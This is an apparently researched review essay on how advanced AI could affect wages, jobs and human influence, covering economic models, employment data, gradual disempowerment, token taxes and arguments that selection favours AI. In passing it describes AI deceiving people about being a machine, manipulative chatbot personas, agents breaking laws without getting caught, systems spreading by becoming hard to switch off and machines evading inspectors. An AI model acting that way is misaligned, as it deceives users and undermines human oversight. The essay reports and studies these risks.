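*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) focuses on the economy's final state. Restrepo, an economist at Yale who sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, assumes that computers can do any work at some finite cost and that the world's supply of computing grows without limit. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, and gives producing energy, feeding people and doing science as likely examples. He calls other work, such as crafts or hospitality, supplementary.

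Restrepo concludes that computers will eventually do all the bottleneck work, with people at most adding to it. Computers would not specialise and leave some of it to people, as Ricardo's argument might suggest, because computers' output would keep growing while people's output stayed the same. The economy would then run short of whatever people made, and it would become profitable to use computers to make that too. Similarly, when a very large country trades with a very small one, the large country makes both goods, and its costs set the prices at which the small one can sell.

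When machines can do every job, a worker's wage equals the value of the computing the worker saves. That wage need not be close to zero. In Restrepo's model, a unit of computing can always produce a certain amount of goods, so its price in goods settles at a fixed level, and so do wages. People doing supplementary work also earn something, but less than it would cost to replace them, because otherwise employers would do so.

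The labour share, the part of national income paid for work, tends to zero because computing keeps growing and the number of people doesn't. Restrepo's limit on it is

labour share ≤ human computing / (human computing + machine computing)

He cites estimates that a brain does 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers together could do about 10²¹. Eight billion brains would do at least 8 × 10²⁵, so the limit is still close to 100%. Machines would match all human brains after another 16 to 23 doublings, which would take about 44 to 62 years at the pace of 1980 to 2007, when the world's computing grew a thousandfold. Growth has been faster since. If computing eventually reached its estimated maximum of 10⁵⁴ operations a second, people's share of the total would be almost nothing.

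People in this world might still work and earn a decent living, but by the removal test, output would barely fall if they all stopped. Restrepo's title refers to this. He writes that today the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working.

### Could wages end up lower than today's?

Restrepo argues that the total paid in wages can't end up below its level before AGI. If a small group of workers moved to a zone without AGI and produced things in the old way, they would earn the old wage. If the wage outside were lower, moving them would raise total output, which is impossible in an economy that already uses its resources efficiently. Particular workers can still lose badly, especially if software improves in jumps and their last remaining task suddenly becomes automatable.

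The zone would also need fields, buildings and tractors, and it would have to rent them at prices set by the automated economy. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, the rent on capital roughly triples once people stop being scarce, and the wage falls 64%, from about 1.40 to 0.50 on their scale. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if production depends on scarce resources besides computing and skill. He expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy, and adds that wages and land rents together would still rise. That total could rise even if wages fell, with the gains going to landowners.

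### Work that machines can't take over yet

The Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti think bottlenecks could hold back the whole process for a long time. In a preliminary paper, *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), they estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. In their view, the economy gains from automation mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. This shift accounts for about half of past growth, according to *Past Automation and Future AI* (Markus' Academy, 2026), a summary of a talk they gave.

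The tasks that remain with people then limit growth, just as the human steps limit the speed of AI research. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so even an infinite amount of it would make the country only about 2% richer if everything else stayed the same. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth won't accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of these limiting tasks. Meanwhile, people who can do the scarce tasks earn high returns. Coey (2026) reports in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that in Jones and Tonetti's simulations, output is 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion becomes detectable some time after 2100.

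This is a good reason to expect a slower transition than AI companies predict, but it protects wages only under three conditions. Machines must remain poor at some essential tasks, even though high wages give employers a strong reason to automate them. There must be enough of these tasks for everyone looking for work, or workers will crowd into them as in the table. And ordinary people must be able to do them. Korinek and Suh also consider workers with different skill levels, and find that a shrinking group of stars could earn ever more while most people's wages fell to the return on capital.

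### Work that people want from people

A different reply is that some customers will pay for a person even when a machine does the job equally well, just as spectators still pay to watch human chess players. Korinek and Suh call jobs that society chooses to keep for people "nostalgic jobs", and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. If there were enough of these jobs, wages could keep growing even after machines can do all work.

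The share of income people would need to spend on human services to keep workers' pay from falling depends on how rich the economy becomes. If workers earn 60 in an economy with an output of 100, and machines raise output to 1,000, people would need to spend 6% of their income on human services for workers to earn 60 again. At 10%, workers would earn 100, and their pay would grow in line with the economy as long as that share held.

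Restrepo doubts that the preference for human workers is as strong as people think. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better machine because it lacked the human touch. If they would not, the human touch is a feature whose absence more computing can make up for, and the carer's wage has a ceiling like any other. The preference also protects wages only if customers can tell whether they are dealing with a human. Korinek and Suh imagine a robot priest that makes a few deliberate mistakes so that nobody notices it is a robot. A law requiring machines to identify themselves would help if it could be enforced.

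Young home health aides in the United States have gained more jobs than older ones, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* (2026). This doesn't test whether people prefer human workers to machines, because no machine can yet do most of the work. Horses offer a slightly better test. The United States now has more than 6 million of them, mostly because people enjoy them. That is about twice as many as in 1960, but only about a quarter of the number that once worked.

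### Living on dividends

Income could also come from owning machines. Korinek and Suh's model assumes a single household that does all the work and owns all the capital, so when wages collapse, the household gains far more in returns than it loses in pay. The simulated economy eventually grows by 18% a year, with a return on capital of 40% after wear and tear. At those rates, someone with $10,000 invested could spend $2,200 in the first year and 18% more every year after that, reaching about $60,000 after 20 years. Korinek and Suh chose the numbers for illustration, so they are not a reliable guide for investors. But if returns were anything like that, a modest holding would make up for a lost wage, and people who own no capital would have no such income to replace theirs.

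The richest tenth of American households own about nine-tenths of household-held shares. For dividends to replace wages, most people would need to acquire capital while they still had wages to save, or governments would have to give it to them. Restrepo suggests taxing the gains to pay everyone an income, or treating computing as a public resource like land and sharing out the returns. Either policy would depend on governments continuing to honour people's claims after they had stopped being useful as workers.

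Governments could also slow automation. Korinek and Suh simulate a planner who does this to make wages grow as fast as possible. Wages rise steadily instead of collapsing, and little output is lost at first. Eventually, though, the economy produces almost 100% less than it could have. A planner who let automation proceed and shared the gains could leave workers far better off, provided the sharing lasted.

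### Young workers in 2026

The best-known evidence on how AI has affected jobs so far comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP up to June 2026. Its main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month. The paper ranks occupations by exposure, meaning how many of their tasks AI could do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations fell by about 11%, while the number in the other three-fifths rose by about 10%. Employment of young people in the most exposed occupations is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%.

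The gap comes mainly from less hiring, not more dismissals. It is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and experienced workers show nothing comparable. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI handles textbook knowledge well, and better than knowledge people get from practice. They found no sign of economy-wide job losses and no clear effect on base pay.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these facts descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, and it is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's data. David Deming, an economist at Harvard, told OPB (*Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*, 2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT, and he suspects remote work is the cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap remains when they control for remote work and has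 kept widening.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) looked at unemployment instead. It used a national survey to follow graduates aged 22 to 25 through June, July and August, when new graduates look for work and their unemployment is usually highest. Their unemployment rate did not jump in summer 2026 compared with the four previous summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either.

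Both findings can be true. If a graduate who would once have become a junior programmer takes a job in a hotel, exposed jobs have one fewer young worker and other jobs have one more. Both changes widen the Stanford gap, but unemployment stays the same.

European figures conflict as well. In November, Germany's ifo Institute reported that the number of 20- to 24-year-olds working full time in highly exposed occupations had fallen by 14% since 2022, from about 279,000 to 239,000. Infostart's *Gazdaságkutató* (2026) reports that ifo calculates this as some 34,000 fewer than would otherwise be expected. But total employment rose by 1.8% in the most exposed occupations and fell by 6.4% in the least exposed. ifo notes that changes in the size of age groups and longer education may explain part of the fall among the young.

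Eurofound, an EU agency, found no disproportionate effect on young people across the EU. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports that the rate at which young people started new jobs fell from 17.9% to 15.9% between 2022 and 2025, while the rate for people aged 30 to 49 fell from 10.2% to 8.9%. The older group's rate fell slightly more in proportion.

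There is less evidence on pay. Edlich and Slok (2026) report in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* that real wage growth fell by 6.7% after 2023 in the occupations that use AI most, with no detectable effect on employment. That is nearly the opposite of the Stanford result. The paper is from Apollo, an investment company, and its data end in 2025, so it deserves some caution.

None of this evidence yet shows which model is right. Jones and Tonetti would expect people to remain necessary and well paid at this stage, but so would Korinek and Suh, in whose model wages keep rising until machines can do most tasks. Restrepo expects total wages to rise throughout the transition if a shortage of computing is what slows it. A fall in hiring for one group of young workers fits all three accounts. Pay for the remaining human tasks after machines have taken over most of the others would be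 better evidence. If that pay fell while machines still couldn't do the tasks, it would support Korinek and Suh's warning that people can be necessary and still poorly paid. Good wage figures before then would offer little reassurance, because in their example the wage is near its peak when machines can do 80% of tasks and has fallen by three-quarters by 90%.

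## Losing influence without a takeover: gradual disempowerment

Dividends or public payments could replace lost wages only as long as governments protected them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give reasons to think that governments might stop, and that companies and culture could also gradually stop serving people's interests. This could happen without AI systems rebelling or anyone planning it. Employers, officials and customers each choose a machine that does some job better than a person, and the choices add up until people have lost most of their influence and can't get it back.

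The argument makes six claims:

1. Economies, governments and cultures mostly produce what people want, but nothing in their nature ensures this.
2. People keep them that way on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because these systems need human work and thought.
3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards things that harm people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
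5. Harm in one system spreads to the others.
6. If enough of them go wrong together, people will be unable to command resources or affect what happens, and may be unable even to feed themselves.

Kulveit and colleagues call a system aligned to the extent that it does what people want. People align a system explicitly when they deliberately steer it through votes, strikes and boycotts. Implicit alignment is a by-product of the system needing people. In Kulveit and colleagues' example, farmers, drivers and baristas supply a cup of coffee because they want wages, and the customer can pay for it because somebody else wants her work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American output, and wages have been about 60% of output for over a century, so the economy consists largely of people making things for other people.

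If machines did the work, the money now paid in wages would go to whoever owned the machines. A boycott by people with little to spend would do little damage, and a strike by workers nobody needed would do none. Much of people's deliberate influence therefore depends on the influence they have without trying, through working and spending, which is easy to overlook because people have always had it.

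### What a government needs from its citizens

Governments need citizens to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers, police and clerks, and this has given citizens bargaining power. In 1971, during the Vietnam War, the United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 after campaigners argued that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote. Kulveit and colleagues add that governments built schools partly because they needed skilled workers, and that investment in education helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies two generations later.

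Soldiers and officials can also refuse orders. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government, and the armed forces waiting in the city let them pass. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. Autonomous weapons would have no personal ties to the protesters, and AI surveillance might let a government break up a protest before anyone marched.

Workers' bargaining power could shrink as they pay a smaller share of taxes. Suppose a government collects 100 a year, with 80 coming from people's work. If a crackdown leads a quarter of its workers to strike or emigrate, it loses 20. If AI companies come to pay 95 and workers only 5, the government loses 1.25 from the same response.

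But being needed has often failed to protect people. Plantations in the American South depended completely on enslaved workers, and North Korea depends on its citizens' labour today. Workers gain rights when they can hurt those in charge by refusing to work, and slaveholders used violence to prevent that. Kulveit and colleagues accept that societies which depended on people have still done abhorrent things. They claim only that dependence limited how badly people could be treated, because a state that failed to meet its people's basic needs eventually collapsed. This protection is weaker than the word "alignment" suggests, but losing it would still matter.

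### Countries that live on oil

Rentier states are countries whose governments get most of their money without taxing their citizens' work, usually from oil. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that AI would put every country in this position. Powerful people and institutions would earn their income from AI and lose their reason to invest in ordinary citizens, much as the rulers of resource-rich states neglect theirs.

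They expect people to lose their place in companies first, through a process they call pyramid replacement. A company stops hiring juniors when an AI system can do a junior's work for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs. It later dismisses the juniors it has, then their managers, and a few companies eventually dismiss the chief executive too. Hiring of young Americans has fallen in jobs exposed to AI, which resembles the start of this process, although economists dispute the cause.

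The comparison with oil fits Equatorial Guinea well. Offshore oil made it one of the richest countries in Africa per head, yet much of its population stayed poor, and the same president has ruled since 1979. Norway doesn't fit, because it found oil in 1969, remained a democracy, and saved the money in a public fund now worth roughly $2 trillion. Botswana has lived largely on diamonds since soon after its independence in 1966, and in 2024 its voters removed the party that had governed since independence. Venezuela held competitive elections for about four decades while living on oil, but later lost its democracy.

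Researchers disagree about whether oil wealth weakens democracy. Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries with oil wealth tend to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over much longer periods, concluded in 2011 that oil wealth does not cause dictatorship. Norway and Botswana suggest that a country can keep accountable institutions if it has them before the resource wealth arrives. But Norway's government still raises most of its budget by taxing people and ordinary businesses, so we can't tell whether it would serve citizens it did not need.

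The Gulf states are another test of the argument. About nine in ten residents of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are foreigners, who do most of the work and have few rights. Citizens, whose work matters much less, receive generous benefits but have little say in government. Being needed has not protected the foreign workers, because an employer can replace one with another from abroad. If AI made everyone as easy to replace, most people would be in the same position unless their government chose to treat them as the Gulf states treat their citizens.

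### Ideas that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a population of ideas, habits and stories that compete to spread. Some, such as good recipes, spread because they help people, while others, such as chain letters, exploit human weaknesses. All of them have needed human hosts, which has limited the harm they could do. For example, the Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade sex, went from several thousand members in the United States in the early nineteenth century to almost none today.

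AI could remove that limit, because models now write, recommend and summarise much of what people read, and they read what other models write. An idea might then spread because models reproduce it easily, regardless of its effect on people. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, manipulative personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers covered the story, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B could adopt a similar personality after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues say this did little harm. People did most of the posting, so Sydney is only weak evidence that ideas could spread without human help.

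The speed of AI persuasion is a more immediate concern. It took people years to learn to recognise spam and online propaganda. AI systems could test thousands of versions of a conspiracy theory and keep the most persuasive, leaving people less time to develop resistance to each one. They can also offer unlimited patience and affection, so many users may prefer their company even if it isolates them.

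This part of the argument is the hardest to test because culture shapes people's preferences as well as serving them. Someone who grows up with an AI companion may sincerely prefer it, and there is no outside standard for judging whether culture has failed her.

### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between these systems can flow in any direction. Voters could regulate companies that stopped serving people, but companies can also use their money to shape laws and public attitudes, as tobacco companies did for decades. AI companies have similar reasons to oppose rules that reduce their profits.

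Even a successful correction in one area can reduce people's influence in another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, people can buy things again, but those who live on that income depend on the government to keep paying and can no longer pressure it by threatening to withhold taxes. Similarly, a government that protects people from manipulative AI content gains the power to decide what they see.

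Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but control a shrinking share of the economy, as in the production web that Critch imagined. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs. Relative disempowerment can become absolute when machines need the same resources as people and drive up their price. For example, a household might earn 100 and spend 20 of it on housing and food, which both need land. If its income triples while AI companies bid up the price of land twentyfold, the same home and food would cost about 400, more than its income of 300.

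Either kind of loss might be temporary. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses the term permanent disempowerment only for cases where people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it, so delegating a task for a while doesn't count. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that people can also lose control without any machine gaining it. For example, if the staff of a benefits office no longer understand its software, perhaps neither people nor the software can direct the office.

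### Letting a chatbot decide

Most of this concerns the future, but some people already hand personal decisions to AI. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They rated three risks: that a conversation would distort the user's view of reality, replace the user's moral judgements with Claude's, or lead the user to let Claude take decisions or actions that ought to express the user's own values. For example, a person who asks Claude to write a public comment on a plan to clear a forest might send one that doesn't reflect her own view of the forest.

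A small model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each risk as none, mild, moderate or severe. A severe risk of distorted beliefs, such as Claude confirming a delusion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe forms of the other two risks were even rarer. At least one moderate or severe risk appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software.

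The team also looked for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of them. In 0.018%, users had acted on Claude's advice or sent messages it had written in ways that did not reflect their values, and many regretted it. These are probably underestimates, since few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice went badly. At 100 million conversations a day, the 0.076% rate of severe cases would mean 76,000 daily.

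The figures are rough. The team reports that more than 95% of Claude's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a rater who always answered "mild" would meet that standard for every conversation except the severe ones. Severe conversations are also rare enough that small errors matter. If Claude wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076%.

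Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe risks more often than to the average conversation. Approval was low where users showed regret about what they had done, but above average where they had adopted false beliefs. People might not notice that they were losing influence, since some of these users liked the conversations that misled them. Developers who train models on such ratings may reinforce the misleading behaviour. Among more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, moderate and severe risks became more common, but Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether the models, the users or the kinds of people who leave ratings had changed.

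None of this measures the loss of influence over institutions. Someone who lets Claude write a break-up message has given up some control over her own life, but her employer and her government need her as much as before. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people who work with AI assistants could link the two kinds of loss, if their output drifts from their own values and still outcompetes work done without AI. They offer no data on this. Two of the four authors also worked on the 2025 paper, and the other two were at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

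### Counting who decides

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026), of the American policy institute RAND, try to define the loss of influence over group decisions precisely enough to measure it. They start from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups decide. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a question when they agree, and minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive. The model tracks how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

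A five-person committee that decides by majority has ten minimal coalitions of three people each. AI can reduce the members' influence in three ways.

The most obvious way people lose influence is by losing their seats. If a five-person committee shrinks to one person and software does the rest of the work, four people no longer have a say.

AI systems could also join the committee. If four join, a majority is five votes out of nine. Only one of the 126 possible five-member majorities consists entirely of people, so the original members can settle a question without AI support only if all five agree. If the AI systems are copies of one model and vote alike, they need only one person's vote to win.

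The third way leaves all the votes with people but lets an AI system choose the options they see. Imagine three councillors deciding what to build on an empty site:

| Councillor | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | park | school | clinic |
| Ben | school | clinic | park |
| Cara | clinic | park | school |

Two of the three councillors prefer the park to the school, two prefer the school to the clinic, and two prefer the clinic to the park. If the council votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins. Software that set the agenda could therefore obtain any of the three results without casting a vote, even though every councillor voted freely.

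Boudreaux considers this the subtlest route, because people don't know about the options they never see. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), he suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision each system handles. These measures can be ambiguous. If a doctor never overrides an AI system, the doctor may have stopped thinking about its recommendations, or the system may be right. Testing the doctor with a few deliberately bad recommendations would help to tell which.

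In the RAND model, the process ends with a single minimal coalition deciding everything. That coalition could be one human dictator, so it matters who is in the coalition as well as how many coalitions there are. Boudreaux gives three reasons people might not recover from such a state: the AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from every institution would be expensive. The model makes these possibilities precise, but it doesn't show how likely they are.

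### Would people fight back?

People may resist gradual disempowerment. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts of it include only feedback in which each loss leads to the next, and leave out opposing feedback such as protest, strikes, new laws and political parties that win votes by opposing AI. He points to the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. He also expects the outcome to vary by region. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's government controls both companies and public debate more tightly.

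In his view, the expectation of powerful AI could change its development before it arrives. He calls such a break a social singularity. Rumours that a bank will fail can make it fail, because customers withdraw their money. A widespread belief that AI will take people's jobs could instead keep that from happening, if it led voters to restrict AI.

Suppose every point of influence people lose causes a further loss of 1.2 points through the effects of one system on another. The losses then grow without limit. If resistance recovers 0.5 points for every point lost, each point lost causes a further loss of only 0.7 points, and an initial loss of one point leads to a total loss of about 3.3 points.

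The criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance through regulation, protest and revolution. They argue that each becomes less effective as companies gain political influence and governments gain better surveillance. They and Jedlička disagree over whether resistance would strengthen or weaken as people lost influence. Jedlička has reason to expect more anger, but angry people need some way to force change. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812, but the machines stayed in use. Hollywood's screenwriters did better in 2023 because the studios still needed them. Their 148-day strike won rules on AI, including that studios could not require them to use it.

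This suggests that resistance works best early, while employers and governments still depend on people. But people may be too comfortable to resist then, as in Critch's production web. Jedlička concedes that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest broke out, and that a government that suppressed it might come out stronger. His argument gives reason to think people are less likely to lose power gradually without a conflict, but it doesn't show that they would win the conflict he expects.

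### An assistant for everyone

A more hopeful reply is that people would have AI on their side too. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, stated this idea in 2019 as the strategy-stealing assumption. The name comes from a proof that the second player in games such as Hex can't have a sure way to win, because the first player could copy it. Christiano assumed that whatever an AI system with its own aims might do to gain influence, people with similar resources and loyal AI assistants could do too. If people began with 99% of the world's resources, they could then expect to keep about 99% of the influence.

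People could have AI assistants defend their interests, which is a strong argument that they needn't lose out merely because machines are more capable. An investor needn't be cleverer than the market if she can hire an adviser who is. But she does need something to invest, and people whose only asset is their work would have nothing for an assistant to defend once that work lost its value.

People also have to live on their wealth. Suppose they own 99% of all capital, AI systems with other aims control the remaining 1%, and both groups earn 20% a year on their capital. If people spend a quarter of their return, their capital grows by 15% a year, and the AI systems, which reinvest everything, catch up after about 108 years. If people spend three-quarters, it takes about 34 years. Christiano listed other ways the assumption could fail. For instance, people need clean air and food, and they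 can be manipulated.

Loyal assistants could even speed up the process. If a restaurant owner asks hers how to raise profits, it may correctly advise her to replace the staff. She keeps the whole gain, while everyone bears the resulting loss of workers' influence. This is why Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning each AI system with its user isn't enough. They also cite the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution with most of the country's wealth and still lost power to factory owners. Some aristocrats bought factories themselves, but too few did for the class to keep its position. They stayed rich for a long time, though, so their decline was relative.

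Assistants might solve the problem if they helped people act together. The restaurant owner and her competitors might all prefer a town where most people had jobs, if each could be sure the others would keep staff too. Software that negotiated such an agreement and checked that everyone followed it would make the strategy-stealing assumption more plausible. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing AI delegates that represent people's interests, and better tools for collective bargaining.

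### Taxing tokens

Governments could also raise money from AI as income from wages falls. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a tax on tokens, the units in which AI companies usually bill for text. At a rate of 10%, a company that charged a customer $1 would owe the government 10 cents. The tax would go to the country where the customer used the model, so countries without AI companies would receive revenue too.

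Companies might report too few tokens, so Irwin and colleagues would require the cloud providers that run the models to check the count. A provider would first test the reported number from outside the model. If that failed, it would apply a standard rate based on average use and, as a last resort, inspect the model's internal workings. The method wouldn't catch people who ran a model on their own computers, which the proposal lists as an unsolved problem. Tax rates would also have to vary by language, since the same sentence uses more tokens in some languages than in others.

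A larger weakness is that the tax covers only final consumers. Irwin and colleagues exempt AI services that one business sells to another, to avoid discouraging investment. A bank that replaced 1,000 clerks with AI agents might therefore pay nothing on the agents' tokens, even though the government would lose the clerks' income tax. If consumers spent $100 billion a year on tokens, a 10% tax would raise $10 billion, compared with the more than $4 trillion the American federal government collects each year in income and payroll taxes.

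Irwin and colleagues support their case by claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are high-income countries. These two countries better illustrate what a token tax might leave unsolved, because their citizens live comfortably but have little say in government. A government funded by AI could likewise pay its people well without needing anything from them. A tax on consumers would keep the government somewhat dependent on ordinary people, since it raises more when they have more to spend, but the government could also collect it from a small rich minority.

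Other proposals try to preserve people's influence directly. Drago and Laine want developers to build AI that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them, and to give ordinary people control over their own systems. Moon and Boudreaux suggest minimum numbers of people in the coalitions that decide military matters, democratic government and critical infrastructure. They also suggest that institutions regularly check whether they can still return decisions to people. For example, an agency might run without its AI systems for one day each month to test whether its staff could still do the work.

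Kulveit and colleagues would add limits on what AI systems may own and decide, but they expect these to be mostly stopgaps and emphasise that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. The more profitable it is to let AI decide, the more companies gain by evading a rule against it. A country that enforces the rule may fall behind others that don't, so the most powerful economies could be those whose people have the least influence.

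## The argument that displacement is certain

People might still halt the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Forrest Landry, a systems theorist and philosopher of design, makes the much stronger claim that once machines can maintain themselves without people, nothing can stop them from eventually making the Earth uninhabitable. He and his supporters call this argument substrate-needs convergence, where "substrate" means the material something is made of. Remmelt Ellen has written many summaries of Landry's work and defended it at length against critics.

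*What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a summary that Ellen helped to edit, sets out the argument in nine steps, which come down to these:

1. No controller, however intelligent, can sense, predict and correct everything that a large machine does to its surroundings.
2. Machinery that repairs, extends and copies itself keeps changing, so some of its parts will start to have effects that nobody intended.
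3. Some of these effects help the parts that cause them to last longer or multiply. Such parts become more common, whatever goals the machinery started with.
4. Holding this process back for good would take more control than any system can have.
5. Machines need conditions that kill living things, and they would outcompete living things.

Landry concludes that the machinery would eventually destroy all biological life as a side effect, even if its designers had given it goals that everyone approved of.

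The summary compares the process to cancer. The immune system destroys most cells that begin multiplying when they shouldn't, but a few evade it and kill the body. The process doesn't require a machine to want anything. Ellen points out that small dinosaurs likewise had no motive for turning the filaments on their front legs into feathers.

Landry and Ellen's argument, as summarised in *Substrate Needs Convergence*, applies only to fully self-sufficient machine ecosystems that persist over time. Cotra's self-sufficient AI would qualify if it also kept learning, but a data centre that needs people to replace its chips would not. In a comment on *The convergent dynamic we missed*, Ellen adds that the argument applies to standardised hardware and not to something built like a living body from its proteins up.

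So Landry and Ellen's claim is conditional. They think people will disappear if someone builds such machinery and it keeps running, and they conclude that the only safe course is not to build it.

### Selection without biology

A better-known argument applies natural selection to AI systems that people still build and use. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) starts from three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. Individuals must vary, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. None of these conditions requires genes, so they can apply to software.

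Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, while a rival tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has all the options of the first, plus illegal ones that are sometimes profitable. If it earns more, other companies will copy it. Hendrycks calls traits like this selfish, meaning they help an AI system spread at people's expense, whether or not the system intends this.

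Evolution has also produced cooperation, but Hendrycks doubts that such cooperation would extend to people. Animals return favours because each has something to offer, and people may have little to offer machines that are better at everything. Animals also help their relatives because they share many genes, but AI systems would have much more in common with one another than with us.

AI systems can meet the three conditions. Developers adapt one model into many versions, build new models from old ones, and drop those that customers don't want. But car designs and languages meet the conditions too, as Hendrycks notes. The conditions guarantee that a population will come to resemble its most-copied members, but they don't determine which traits get copied. Hendrycks describes how Google's Chrome displaced Microsoft's Internet Explorer, which had become slow, unstable and insecure, so selection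 there gave users more of what they wanted.

An AI system could also spread by merely seeming useful, or by becoming hard to switch off. Whether harmful traits spread therefore depends on who is choosing and how much they can see. Hendrycks argues that the only open question is how strong selection will be, and that this depends on how fast AI systems change, how varied they are, and how fiercely companies and countries compete. He expects a bad outcome by default but thinks people can still prevent it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he wrote with colleagues, calls an ecosystem of competing AIs likely and says that controlling it may be difficult.

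### A one-point advantage

Even a small advantage is enough if it lasts. Imagine that one group of machines ignores people's interests and grows by 6% a year, while all the others respect them and grow by 5%. The first group starts with 1% of the total, so the others are 99 times as large. Each year the ratio shrinks by a factor of 1.06/1.05, and the groups are equal after *t* years, where

(1.06 / 1.05)ᵗ = 99, so *t* = ln 99 / ln(1.06 / 1.05) ≈ 485

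The starting share matters much less than the size of the advantage. In each row below, the other group grows by 5% a year:

| First group's growth | Starting share | Years until it has half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 99 |
| 6% | 1% | 485 |
| 6% | 0.01% | 972 |
| 5.5% | 1% | 967 |
| 5% | 1% | never; its share stays at 1% |
| 4% | 1% | never; its share halves in about 73 years |

A tax could produce any of the last three rows. Taking a sixth of the faster group's growth would cut that growth from 6% to 5% and remove the group's advantage, while a tax half as large would only double the time. Inspectors could do the same by finding and shutting down machines. If they removed 1% of the faster group each year, its net growth would be 1.06 × 0.99 − 1, or 4.94%, and its share would slowly fall.

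Enforcement therefore has to continue, though it doesn't have to be perfect. If inspectors removed 99% of the faster group in one raid and then stopped, the survivors would start from a share of about 0.01% and still reach half after 972 years. The same would happen if 1% of the group were permanently undetectable and inspectors removed the rest.

Ellen's case relies on this possibility. In *The Control Problem*, he argues that a system that corrects every error it detects leaves the undetected ones to grow. But an inspector can also find errors by noticing their growth. If a group of machines is taking over the world's electricity, the meters will show it, even if nobody can find anything wrong with the machines' software.

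That works only if the inspector has time to act. With a one-point advantage per year, the inspector would have centuries. But Hendrycks stresses that the number of generations is what matters, and software can pass through many in a day. If the same advantage applied to each daily generation, the faster group would reach half in about 16 months. New chips and power stations take longer to build, so this speed could apply only to each group's share of existing computers.

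### Exact copies and single systems

Selection needs variation, and computers can copy files almost perfectly. One critic of *The Control Problem* suggests that a well-designed AI system could build a successor whose error correction is so good that its copies would practically never change before the end of the universe. This is realistic for stored files. A program can check a copy by comparing its 256-bit fingerprint with the original's, and the chance that a randomly damaged file has the same fingerprint is about one in 10⁷⁷.

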